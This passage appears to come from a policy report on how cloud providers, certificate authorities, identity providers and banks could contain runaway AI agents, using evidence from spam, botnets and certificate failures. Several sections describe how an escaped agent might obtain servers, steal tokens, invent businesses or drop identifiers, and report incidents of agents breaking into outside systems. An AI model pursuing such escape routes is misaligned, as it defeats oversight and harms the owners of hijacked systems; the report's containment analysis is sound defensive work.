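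That figure makes the networks look better than they are, because many home routers rewrite source addresses, which blocks spoofing by accident. The table leaves out tests from behind such routers. Its latest row comes from *State of IP Spoofing*, a page of running totals from CAIDA, the research group that runs the project.

| Period | Networks that let out some spoofed packets | Address blocks that did |
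|---|---|---|
| One week in May 2006 | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Year to August 2019 | 30.5% | 14.9% |
| Year to November 2026 | 26.0% | 15.3% |

Volunteers decide which networks the project tests, and the mix varies from year to year, so small changes in the results mean little. But twenty years of measurements show no large increase in the use of a precaution that engineers have recommended since about 2000.

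Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much worse figure in *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*. They found no outbound filter in 85.8 per cent of the 2,648 networks they measured in January 2026, partly by bouncing packets off misconfigured devices inside other people's networks. One version of this method can reveal a missing filter but can't confirm that one is present, so the figure probably overstates the share of networks without a filter.

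Even at the lower figures, attackers can easily find a network that allows spoofing. If 15 per cent of address blocks allow it, an attacker who can send from ten blocks chosen at random has an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. As the weakest-link rule predicts, networks without the filter largely undo the protection provided by those that installed it.

The project also tested an inbound filter, which mainly protects the network that installs it. This filter drops packets that arrive from outside with a source address from inside the network, which an attacker could use to pose as a trusted machine. The project found that 67 per cent of networks lacked the filter in at least part of their address space. This suggests that providers also neglect their own safety, because if they neglected only other people's, the inbound filter should be the more common of the two.

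The comparison is imperfect because the two filters prevent different amounts of harm and engineers have campaigned harder for the outbound one, but it still suggests that selfishness explains only some of the neglect. Luckie and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 84 network operators, which found that they lacked the time and knowledge to keep such filters accurate. Making operators pay for the harm to others would give them a reason to find the time, but a filter that needs no attention from them might do more. Luckie and colleagues think only equipment makers can reach the remaining networks, by switching the filter on by default.

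### Warnings, public lists and promises

Between 2016 and 2018, the Spoofer project sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test. The repair rate did not drop when the emails stopped, so Luckie and colleagues concluded that the emails had no measurable effect. In April 2018, the project began posting monthly lists of failing networks to regional mailing lists for network engineers. Repairs then rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month.

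There was no control group, and a national training programme was under way in Brazil, where repairs rose most. Public embarrassment probably still helped, since the share of failing networks that made a repair also rose in the United States, from 16 to 24 per cent. But by August 2019, the project had seen repairs in only 352 address blocks and no sign of repair in 4,480.

Pledges had even less effect. Most members of MANRS, a voluntary scheme for safer internet routing, had pledged to install the filter. In tests that members probably ran themselves, as the scheme asks them to do on joining, only 11 per cent failed. In tests that visitors to their networks probably ran, 25 per cent failed, about the same as the 22 per cent for networks in general. A cloud provider's own report that it checks its customers deserves similar caution until an outsider has tested those checks by trying to open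 an account.

Some companies may gain from the problem, because many cloud providers sell protection against the attacks that spoofing makes possible. Luckie and colleagues relay a single second-hand account that a draft US government standard for buying cloud services required the filter until cloud providers objected that it was too hard to implement. But Wang and colleagues name DigitalOcean as one of the few large networks that filter outgoing packets almost everywhere they tested.

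### Infected machines and their internet providers

A botnet is a group of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. In the 2000s, botnets sent most of the world's spam. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) located infected machines using a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used. Between 2005 and 2008, the trap received 63 billion spam messages and connection attempts from 138 million internet addresses. The researchers traced about two-thirds of these addresses to 200 internet providers in 40 countries.

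Ten providers accounted for about 30 per cent of all the addresses worldwide, and fifty for more than half. The next 150 added only eight percentage points. Although tens of thousands of companies provide internet access, this concentration made a clean-up easier to organise, because the providers that mattered most were large, well known and within reach of governments.

The number of infected machines often differed a hundredfold between providers of similar size, and more than tenfold even when they were in the same country. The same 28 providers were among the fifty worst for their size in all four years. Counting internet addresses is an imperfect way to count machines, since several machines can share one address and one machine can use several in turn. But van Eeten and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted spam messages or used daily averages.

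Companies that face the same laws and similar competition can therefore make very different choices about security. Providers with higher revenue per customer did no better, so thin margins don't obviously explain poor security. Large providers had slightly fewer infections per customer than small ones, possibly because they had automated more of the work. The evidence that government action helps is weaker. Countries in an international anti-spam partnership had fewer infections in simple comparisons, but one of the more detailed statistical models associated membership with more infections.

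Most providers probably did far less than they could have. One with more than four million customers told researchers it contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. At the 5 per cent infection rate that experts then thought typical, it would have had about 200,000 infected machines. Even at 1 per cent, it would have had 40,000 and contacted the owners of only one in forty each month.

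In 2012, an advisory group to the US Federal Communications Commission wrote a voluntary code for fighting botnets. Luckie and colleagues report that internet providers refused to say publicly whether they would follow it, so nobody could tell whether it worked.

The concentration of infected machines is less encouraging for containing AI agents than for reducing spam. Spam roughly follows the summation rule, so a complete cleanup by the ten worst providers would have removed almost a third of the sources. A runaway agent, however, needs only one host. Van Eeten and colleagues similarly note that some other crimes thrive on "bulletproof" hosts, which ignore complaints about their customers. Efforts by the biggest cloud providers would help most against an agent that needs many specialised chips, because few companies can supply them.

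### Cutting off McColo

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the operators of several major botnets. These operators used its servers to send orders to infected machines around the world. On November 11, 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after the Washington Post showed them evidence of what it was hosting.

Spam fell at once. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, saw a drop of about 60 per cent (*Another one bytes the dust*), while other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Much of the disagreement arose because people counted spam at different stages of filtering. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and confirmed a large fall. The messages that disappeared were disproportionately those that blacklists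 and other simple checks would have stopped anyway, so a company that counted only the spam reaching its last filter saw a smaller change.

The McColo shutdown reduced spam only temporarily. Four days later, McColo reconnected through a reseller, and its botnets sent spam again for a few hours until the network supplying the connection cancelled it. Some of the control servers were soon moving to Russia. Spam began to rise again after two weeks and was back to its old level in four months, according to Martin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that the total volume recovered, although 87 per cent of spam-sending regions saw some reduction.

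If spam fell by 60 per cent and then rose back in a straight line over four months, the shutdown prevented a little more than one month's normal volume of spam. That is a large effect for two companies dropping one customer. But the botnets' owners were still free, and many of their control servers had already moved once, to McColo from Atrivo, a host that had recently gone offline. Google's researchers thought that spammers were also learning from the shutdown and building botnets that would better survive the next one.

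This is displacement within a layer, and a runaway agent might likewise move from one cloud to another. But the botnets' owners could rebuild because they were people somewhere else, whereas an agent can't do anything once its only server shuts down. Cutting off a server could therefore be much more effective against an agent than it was against spammers, provided the agent has no copy elsewhere and nobody restarts it. The cloud provider should still warn others in case there is a copy.

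The McColo case also shows how slowly a provider may act when the harm falls on others. Spamhaus and others had complained about McColo for years, but its two suppliers acted only when a newspaper was about to publicize their role.

### Checking who rents the computers

Cloud providers might avoid some of these problems by checking customers before renting to them. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, proposed making these know-your-customer checks compulsory. US cloud providers would have had to identify, assess and track their foreign customers (Egan, Simon and colleagues, *Know Your Cloud Customer*, 2024). BIS could also have restricted or banned dealings with foreign customers, or whole jurisdictions, that it found to be abusing US clouds for cyberattacks.

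Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) adds that the duty would also have applied to companies that resell cloud services, and that providers would have had to report some foreign customers who trained powerful AI models. BIS took comments until April 29, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. The proposal appears to have stalled.

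The customer checks that did take effect came through export controls on chips. In January 2026, BIS eased its policy on selling certain advanced AI chips to China and Macau, but attached conditions. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a buyer there must vet its own customers, including remote users of the chips, to keep out military users and companies on US blacklists. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that the export licence applicant must describe the buyer's checks to BIS and list any intended cloud customers in certain countries.

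A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

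None of these rules targets runaway agents, and the November rule would probably miss most of them. It applies based on where a customer's parent company is located, so an agent posing as a small business in Ohio would raise no question. An agent that gets its model from elsewhere and needs only a modest server for its scaffold might also fall well below "significant" computing. The rule may still help indirectly. A data centre that has to know who owns its customers needs staff and records, and could extend the same checks to other customers at less cost than starting from nothing.

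The abandoned approach was closer to what containment needs, since it would have applied to ordinary cloud accounts. It would have covered only foreign customers, but that limit matters less because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. But an identity check establishes only who opened an account. It would not stop an agent from using its operator's existing account or one that a willing person opened for it. In those cases, the provider would have to notice what the agent was doing, and the customer's name would mainly help the provider know whom to contact.

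### Can agents get computing by themselves?

Few tests of this ability have been published, and they go out of date quickly. The most direct is RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in April 2025. It breaks self-replication into 86 tasks, including obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files and staying in operation. The five models tested could set up servers at cloud providers but struggled to pass customer checks. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

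That result suggested that customer checks were a real obstacle in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable agents of late 2026. The incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret because nobody designed them as measurements. In July, OpenAI's agents gained access to outside computers by taking over a Modal customer's exposed application, so no cloud provider had the chance to check them as new customers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to find the money for a phone number. The evidence is thin, but agents may find it easier to take over computers than to rent them.

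A new round of tests should report renting and stealing servers separately, because customer checks affect only renting. Suppose an agent has a 65 per cent chance of renting a server and, independently, a 40 per cent chance of finding one it can break into. Its overall chance of getting a server is 79 per cent. If strict checks at every cloud provider cut its chance of renting to 10 per cent, its overall chance would fall to 46 per cent. Further checks could not bring that below 40 per cent, because the agent could still break into a server.

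Botnets show how much computing power can be stolen. The 5 per cent infection rate that van Eeten and colleagues cite would have meant tens of millions of infected machines worldwide, though the estimate is nearly twenty years old. Most home computers can't run a large AI model, but they can run a scaffold that sends prompts to a model elsewhere. The company supplying that model could then notice the agent and cut it off.

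Open-weight models remove that safeguard. Their developers publish the files that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without an account at a lab. Hugging Face used one when commercial models refused to help with its investigation, and a malicious user could do the same. An agent built on an open-weight model would not need to steal the files to copy itself. It would still need suitable chips, so clouds and chip sellers keep some control over the larger models, but smaller models run on an ordinary desktop computer.

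If someone runs such an agent at home or on a hijacked home computer, no cloud provider has a customer to check. The internet provider still carries the agent's traffic and could disconnect the machine once somebody reported an attack from it. Van Eeten and colleagues' findings suggest that some providers would do this much faster than others.

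## Identity providers: evidence from certificate authorities and stolen credentials

Many services accept an identity provider's credentials without checking the holder again, so one false or stolen credential can give access to all of them. The certificate system that lets web browsers recognise websites is the closest thing to a natural experiment with such providers. It failed badly in 2011, and browser makers have since rebuilt much of it.

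### Why one careless issuer endangers every website

A bank's website sends a certificate so that browsers can tell the real site from an impostor's. The certificate is a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the site. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust, and a browser accepts any certificate that traces back to one of them.

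Any certificate authority can sign a certificate for any website. In the early 2010s, somewhere between 250 and 700 organisations in 57 countries could do so. Even if a bank bought its certificate from the most careful authority, an attacker could still get one in the bank's name from the most careless.

Suppose there are 500 issuers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a serious break-in. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 per cent, and any break-in endangers every website. If browsers accepted a site's certificate only from the issuer the site had chosen, that site's risk would be 0.1 per cent.

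### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government's online services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in at DigiNotar and published its final findings in *Black Tulip* (2012). An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, reached the certificate servers on July 1 and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem.

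DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for google.com. Somebody used it for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and its users, until a copy appeared in public on August 28. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. This is only a rough count of people, since several can share one address. The investigators found 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with their records.

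Google's users had no dealings with DigiNotar, and Google could not have protected them by choosing a better issuer for its own certificates. Outside inspection had not helped either, since DigiNotar had passed its regular audits despite skipping 30 critical software updates.

Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company soon went bankrupt. Rejecting the certificates also hurt DigiNotar's legitimate customers. According to the programme of 29C3, a hacker conference, the Dutch authorities persuaded Microsoft to delay its browser update so that online services could keep running.

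### Why customers did not reward safer issuers

The expensive brands of certificate sold best, even though certificates of the same type are interchangeable. One might have expected buyers to choose the cheapest and issuers to save money on security. In March 2013, a basic GeoTrust certificate cost $149 and had a much larger market share than a $16 one from Gandi. For certificates with the most thorough identity checks, Verisign charged about $1,000 and had 63 per cent of the market, while GoDaddy charged $100 and had 5 per cent. (The market shares come from 2010 data.) Three companies issued about three-quarters of all certificates.

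Buyers were paying for technical support, a brand that would protect them from blame, and an issuer too big for browser makers to remove. A single GoDaddy authority had signed 26 per cent of the valid certificates in use, so rejecting it would have disrupted about a quarter of the secure web. Three of the four market leaders had suffered break-ins and kept their customers.

So customers were willing to pay for security, but they couldn't tell how careful an issuer was, and even a perfect issuer couldn't protect them from other issuers' mistakes. Even if customers had spent more, it would therefore have done little to fix the problem.

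### How browser makers raised the minimum

Browser makers, unlike customers, could refuse an issuer's certificates everywhere at once. They also had a reason to act, because the victims were their users. Google had two reasons, because it made a browser and owned the website that the attacker had impersonated. Gasser (2018) describes Google's work on public certificate logs as an affected party's response to such attacks. As under the summation rule, a company with a large stake did work that protected many others.

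The first part of the remedy was a minimum standard. In 2011, the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of issuers and browser makers, published rules for issuing certificates, and browser makers began to enforce them.

The second part was certificate transparency, a system of public logs. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several logs, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to list it, usually within 24 hours. Browsers reject certificates with too few of these promises. Anyone can search the logs, so website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

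Treitz (2026) reports that all the major browsers now support Certificate Transparency (*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*). The system exposes false certificates but does not prevent them, and a dishonest log operator could promise to list a certificate and never do so. In a formal analysis, Treitz finds that a further check can remove the need to trust the logs. Google runs this check on a sample of certificates from Chrome users who opt in.

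The third part was removal. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* reports that Google, by monitoring the logs, found an unauthorised google.com certificate from Symantec in 2015. Symantec had issued more than 100 test certificates for 76 domains without their owners' permission. After more than 100 further certificates issued without proper checks were discovered in 2017, all the major platforms stopped trusting Symantec, even though it had been the largest commercial issuer.

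Removal has since become less disruptive. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from two issuers, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, because they had repeatedly failed to follow the rules. Chrome kept accepting certificates with log timestamps from before August 2025, so websites had time to find another issuer. A browser maker can threaten removal more credibly if removing an issuer doesn't break thousands of websites.

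### Did the remedy work?

Kumar, Wang and colleagues provide the best measurements in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*. They tested certificates automatically against the published rules and found that the share with errors fell from 12.4 per cent in 2012 to 0.02 per cent in 2017. The number with errors also fell, from 287,454 to 23,207, so growth in the number of good certificates explains only part of the decline.

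These were mistakes of form, such as a missing field. The test could not detect whether an issuer had checked the applicant, so the fall is indirect evidence about security. The public logs also can't explain most of the fall, because the error rate had already dropped to 0.5 per cent by 2015, two years before Google announced that Chrome would require logging. The minimum standard and the growth of large, automated issuers are more likely causes.

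The average also hides the issuers that matter most under the weakest-link rule. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates automatically, made errors in only 13 of its 37 million certificates. But nearly half of all issuing organisations made errors in at least 10 per cent of theirs. Most of these were small, as DigiNotar had been, and Kumar and colleagues found that the security community rarely discussed them.

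SSLMate's list, which ends in 2018, includes no break-in after DigiNotar's that is known to have done as much harm. The extent of a 2014 break-in at an Indian issuer remains unknown, however. SSLMate sells log monitoring, so it has an interest in stressing what the logs reveal, but the Symantec case is good evidence that people can use them to catch a powerful issuer.

The logs help only if somebody checks them. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that it missed twelve unauthorised certificates that the Croatian issuer Fina created for one of Cloudflare's own internet addresses between February 2024 and August 2025. It missed them even though it runs public logs and a service that alerts customers to such certificates. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

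Fina was on Microsoft's list of trusted issuers but not on those of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple or Android. A strict browser maker can therefore protect its own users even when another is lax, a private benefit that a network operator doesn't get from filtering forged traffic. Cloudflare also notes that Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust after November 2024, so issuers still face a real threat of removal.

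### One provider that everyone uses

With fewer issuers, there are fewer weak links, but each failure can affect more customers. In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and compromised the mailboxes of more than 500 people. It used a stolen Microsoft signing key to create its own login tokens, which are credentials that a service accepts in place of a password. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included outside experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

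Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open essentially any account on Microsoft's business email service. Microsoft could not establish how or when the group had stolen the key. The Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, which suggests that suitable precautions were affordable.

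The State Department discovered the intrusion, and its warning led Microsoft to the other 21 organisations. Detection was a best-shot good here, as it was in the Hugging Face case. But the department could see the relevant log only because it paid for a premium licence. By charging extra for the log, Microsoft reduced the number of customers who might have raised the alarm. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge.

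Browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates. Nobody could cut off Microsoft in the same way, because the governments and companies that depended on its email could not drop it overnight. The threat of losing them therefore gave Microsoft only a weak incentive to improve its security.

### Stolen tokens that open hundreds of companies

A company can hold credentials for other companies' accounts without calling itself an identity provider. Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let it read its customers' records at Salesforce and other services. OAuth is a common standard for giving one program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a thief used Drift's tokens to copy data between August 8 and 18, 2025, then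 searched the data for more passwords and keys. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on August 20. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

In June 2026, hackers used the same method through Klue, a market intelligence company. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed that the breach affected them, so the victims were not only companies that neglect security.

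| Incident | What the intruders used | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Control of an issuer's servers | 531 false certificates, about 300,000 internet addresses |
| Microsoft, 2023 | One signing key | 22 organisations, more than 500 people |
| Drift, 2025 | Tokens held for customers | Possibly more than 700 organisations |
| Klue, 2026 | Tokens held for customers | At least five cybersecurity firms |

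The victim counts are rough. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift and Klue thefts, among others, to one criminal group. It gives a total of up to 700 victims over a year, which is no more than the estimate for Drift alone.

Suppose a breach would cost a provider like Salesloft $2 million and each of 700 customers $100,000. A $500,000 precaution would make a breach 5 percentage points less likely. This would save the provider only $100,000 on average, so it wouldn't buy the precaution, even though the provider and customers together would save an average of $3.6 million. The customers could cover the whole cost by paying about $714 each, and each would save an average of $5,000.

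Unlike DigiNotar, an identity provider could recover the cost of the precaution through its prices, since the main victims are its own customers. But customers would have to know that the provider had taken the precaution, and the certificate market suggests that buyers are bad at judging this. An independent test of providers' security might therefore help more here than it could have for web certificates.

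### Identifiers for AI agents

Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. A service could use the identifier to look up who is responsible for the agent and what an auditor has certified about it, such as which tools it can use. The identifier would also connect an agent to any sub-agents it created. An OAuth token can't do this, because it works at a single service and doesn't connect an agent's actions there with its actions elsewhere.

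Discussion of standards in 2026 has moved in the same direction. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper with funding from Microsoft, recommend keeping records of how authority passes from one agent to another. They also want an agent's permissions to depend on its continuing behaviour, so that its operator or a service can withdraw them when the risk changes.

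Withdrawing a permission has to include undoing whatever an intruder gained while it lasted. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) reports that attackers with stolen tokens also registered 48 devices of their own. Cancelling the tokens might not have removed the devices. Short-lived tokens have a similar limit, because many systems also issue refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access.

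Chan and colleagues leave open who should issue the identifiers. A lab or cloud provider is the obvious candidate, since it already knows its customer, can see what the agent is doing, and could revoke an identifier quickly. But it would have a commercial reason to hesitate if the agent belonged to a large customer or to the company itself. An independent issuer would have less of a conflict of interest but also less information. A reasonable compromise is to let labs and cloud providers issue identifiers while the services that agents most need decide which issuers to accept, as browser makers do with certificate authorities.

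If operators pay for certification, issuers may compete to approve them. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study found that websites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without. Services that accept the identifiers have a better reason to pay for real checks, because they suffer when a check fails. But each would prefer that the others pay, so they would probably need a shared fee.

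The web's remedy would also work less well for runaway agents than for false websites. DigiNotar's intruder needed a certificate in Google's name, which Google could have recognised as false in a public log. A runaway agent can instead invent a small business, which has no real owner to notice the false entry. Even if each issuer could vouch only for its own customers, a careless issuer could still accept an invented business as a customer. Containment therefore depends more on the minimum standard and the removal of bad issuers than on public logs.

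### Privacy, exclusion and power

An identifier that follows an agent everywhere could also reveal what its user reads, buys and asks. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and deter whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only when necessary, or that the identifier could confirm only that a real person is responsible. These measures would answer much of the objection, although the intermediary would attract thieves. Browser makers faced a similar privacy problem and decided against having browsers look up every certificate in the logs, partly because the lookups would have revealed which websites people visited.

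Identity checks can also exclude people without the right documents and small developers who can't afford the process. Let's Encrypt's checks are free and reliable, but they verify only control of a website, which is much easier to automate than verifying a person. Requiring an identifier to rent powerful servers or move large sums would be fairer than requiring one to read a public web page.

The concentration of power is harder to avoid. With three issuers instead of 500, each with the same 0.1 per cent risk, the chance of a break-in somewhere would fall from 39 to 0.3 per cent. But those three could decide whose agents may do business online, and some might sell agents themselves. Google already makes a leading browser, decides which certificate issuers the browser accepts and runs the extra check on the logs. It limits this power somewhat by publishing its criteria and its reasons for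 each removal. An agent developer would also need a way to appeal to somebody other than a competitor.

### Agents without identifiers

Some agents would carry no identifier, including many that people build on open-weight models and run at home. Chan and colleagues point out that the certification of companies may achieve little if many users modify and run their own agents. An agent that escaped from its operator could also drop its identifier to make itself harder to find.

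Services could refuse agents that lack identifiers only if they could recognise them as agents. Ordinary software has no such identifiers, and Chan and colleagues think extending them to all software would be infeasible. An agent could also use a website as a person would, and the CAPTCHAs that websites use to tell people from machines are unreliable.

Other agents would use somebody else's identity. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials at Hugging Face, so an identifier attached to those accounts would have identified the wrong person. The supply of such credentials is growing. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing tokens that give access to AI models. A runaway agent with a stolen token could run on a commercial model at another customer's expense, and the lab would see only an already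 approved customer.

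## Banks and payment firms: evidence from spam, phishing and scam losses

In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said that outside AI agents could not move their customers' money. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Schwab was blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, dozens of times a week. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, adds that Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside agents, though most banks let agents read account information or are moving toward allowing it.

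In November, banks became concerned about their own AI agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes how several large and mid-sized banks responded to the Hugging Face intrusion. They limited how long an agent can keep working, blocked its access to passwords and separated it from critical systems. They also made plans to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down.

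### Whom the restrictions protect

Most of the agents that banks blocked were using a customer's password with the customer's permission. Banks often can't tell such an agent from one that has taken over an account, so they block both. This protects customers from theft and banks from disputes over who authorised a payment.

Blocking AI agents also protects a bank's profits. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) cites a warning from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 per cent. The average US checking account pays 0.1 per cent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3 per cent on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Agents pose a real danger to customers,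 but the banks would have a financial reason to keep them out even if they didn't.

A bank that blocks agents from its customers' accounts does little to protect other companies. A runaway agent that can't get into somebody's account at JPMorgan can try another bank, or open its own account in the name of an invented business. Only checks on new accounts would stop the second method.

In *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, Beliūnas (2026) argues that under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, customers who share a password with an agent may also have to bear the losses it causes. If so, banks have less reason to learn to tell good agents from bad ones. But Bank of America is working with agent developers on liability rules. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, Daly (2026) quotes the head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards,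 as saying that banks are right to block agents until they carry credentials a bank can verify.

The limits on banks' own agents do more to protect outsiders, because those agents, like a lab's, could escape and break into other companies. The bank's interest largely matches the public's, since an escaped agent would probably damage the bank's own systems first.

The harm to others could still be much larger. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, used data on payments between banks to simulate a cyberattack that leaves one bank able to receive money but not send it. The bank absorbs cash that other banks were counting on. In the simulation, an attack on one of the five most active US banks affected 38 per cent of the network on average. If other banks responded by hoarding cash, the missing payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily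 GDP. Disruptions that began at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could also impair much of the system.

These results come from simulations, and emergency lending by the Federal Reserve could reduce the damage. But they suggest that even a fairly small bank would spend far too little on preventing an outage if it considered only its own losses.

### Cutting off the spammers' banks

Spam is the best-documented case of payment firms trying to stop an activity by refusing to process its payments. In the early 2010s, spammers advertised medicines and pirated software for online sellers, who paid them a commission on each sale. The sellers relied on card payments, which required an account at a bank willing to take them as merchants.

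Few banks would handle payments for sites advertised in spam. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) report in *Priceless* that their earlier research found just three banks doing so for the sites advertised in more than 95 per cent of the spam studied. A seller could replace a lost web address in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue to cover refunds and fines.

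McCoy and colleagues studied attacks on this weak point by placing 429 successful orders with 40 groups of sellers over about two years. Their card issuers told them where each payment went. In November 2011, owners of the genuine brands began making their own test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which could fine the seller's bank. Savage (2013) identifies Microsoft as a source of these complaints.

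In all but a handful of cases, the account was out of use within 30 days of a complaint. The table compares what happened to the researchers' next orders from the same sellers with what happened when an account went out of use without a known complaint.

| Goods | Complaint | Accounts | Seller used the same bank | Seller used a different bank | No further order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
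| Medicines | No | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines | Yes | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software | No | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software | Yes | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints mainly pushed medicine sellers to other banks. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop taking orders after a complaint as without one, but this comparison rests on only 16 accounts. The brand owners also chose where to complain, and some sellers that stopped may have found a new bank later.

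Messages between the sellers strengthen the evidence for an effect on software sellers. One group told its advertisers in late November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member soon wrote that every such software programme had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this success to persistent complaints, which covered all the software sellers and followed each one to its next bank, so even a bank that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to accept them. The complaints about medicines were less comprehensive, and the medicine sellers were richer and more sophisticated.

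As the weakest-link rule predicts within a layer, the trade moved elsewhere when only some accounts were closed, but closing every new account a seller opened could end it. The card networks could enforce such closures because every bank that accepts their cards has to follow their rules, much as every certificate issuer depends on the browser makers.

Sellers adapted in several ways. Two software groups kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner had the right to complain about it. Others disguised what they sold with false category codes, such as cosmetics or groceries. Nearly 90 per cent of medicine payments carried the correct code when the study began in 2010, but about 70 per cent carried a false one in the last two months. Some sellers tried to screen out test buyers by asking for identity documents, which also drove away real customers.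 One advertiser complained that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through. McCoy (2016) later described rogue payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

The pressure on banks may not have lasted either. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* reports that Visa and Mastercard kept processing payments for dubious merchants after customers complained, while the merchants found new bank accounts. The two card networks earn fees from these payments. They seem to have acted most effectively when a company as large as Microsoft kept supplying the evidence, and deceived shoppers have no comparable company collecting evidence for them.

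### Takedown firms that kept their lists to themselves

Phishing is an example of companies failing to warn one another. A phishing site imitates a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. In the 2000s, banks hired specialist "takedown" firms to find such sites and get them removed. Each firm kept its own list and acted only for its own clients, so one firm often knew of a site that another was supposed to remove.

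Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton obtained six months of phishing-site lists from several sources, including two takedown firms, and tracked how long each site survived. They summarise the results in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Sites stayed up about five days longer if the firm responsible for removing them never learned of them, and about two days longer if it learned of them later than somebody else. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that the responsible firm didn't know about more than a third of the pages that impersonated banks.

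Moore and his colleagues estimated that a typical site fooled 20 people a day, so five more days would mean about 100 more victims. Light Blue Touchpaper (2009) reports that a follow-up study with Henry Stern found spammers still sending new messages for 75 per cent of the sites that had survived a week, so most of these older sites could still draw new victims.

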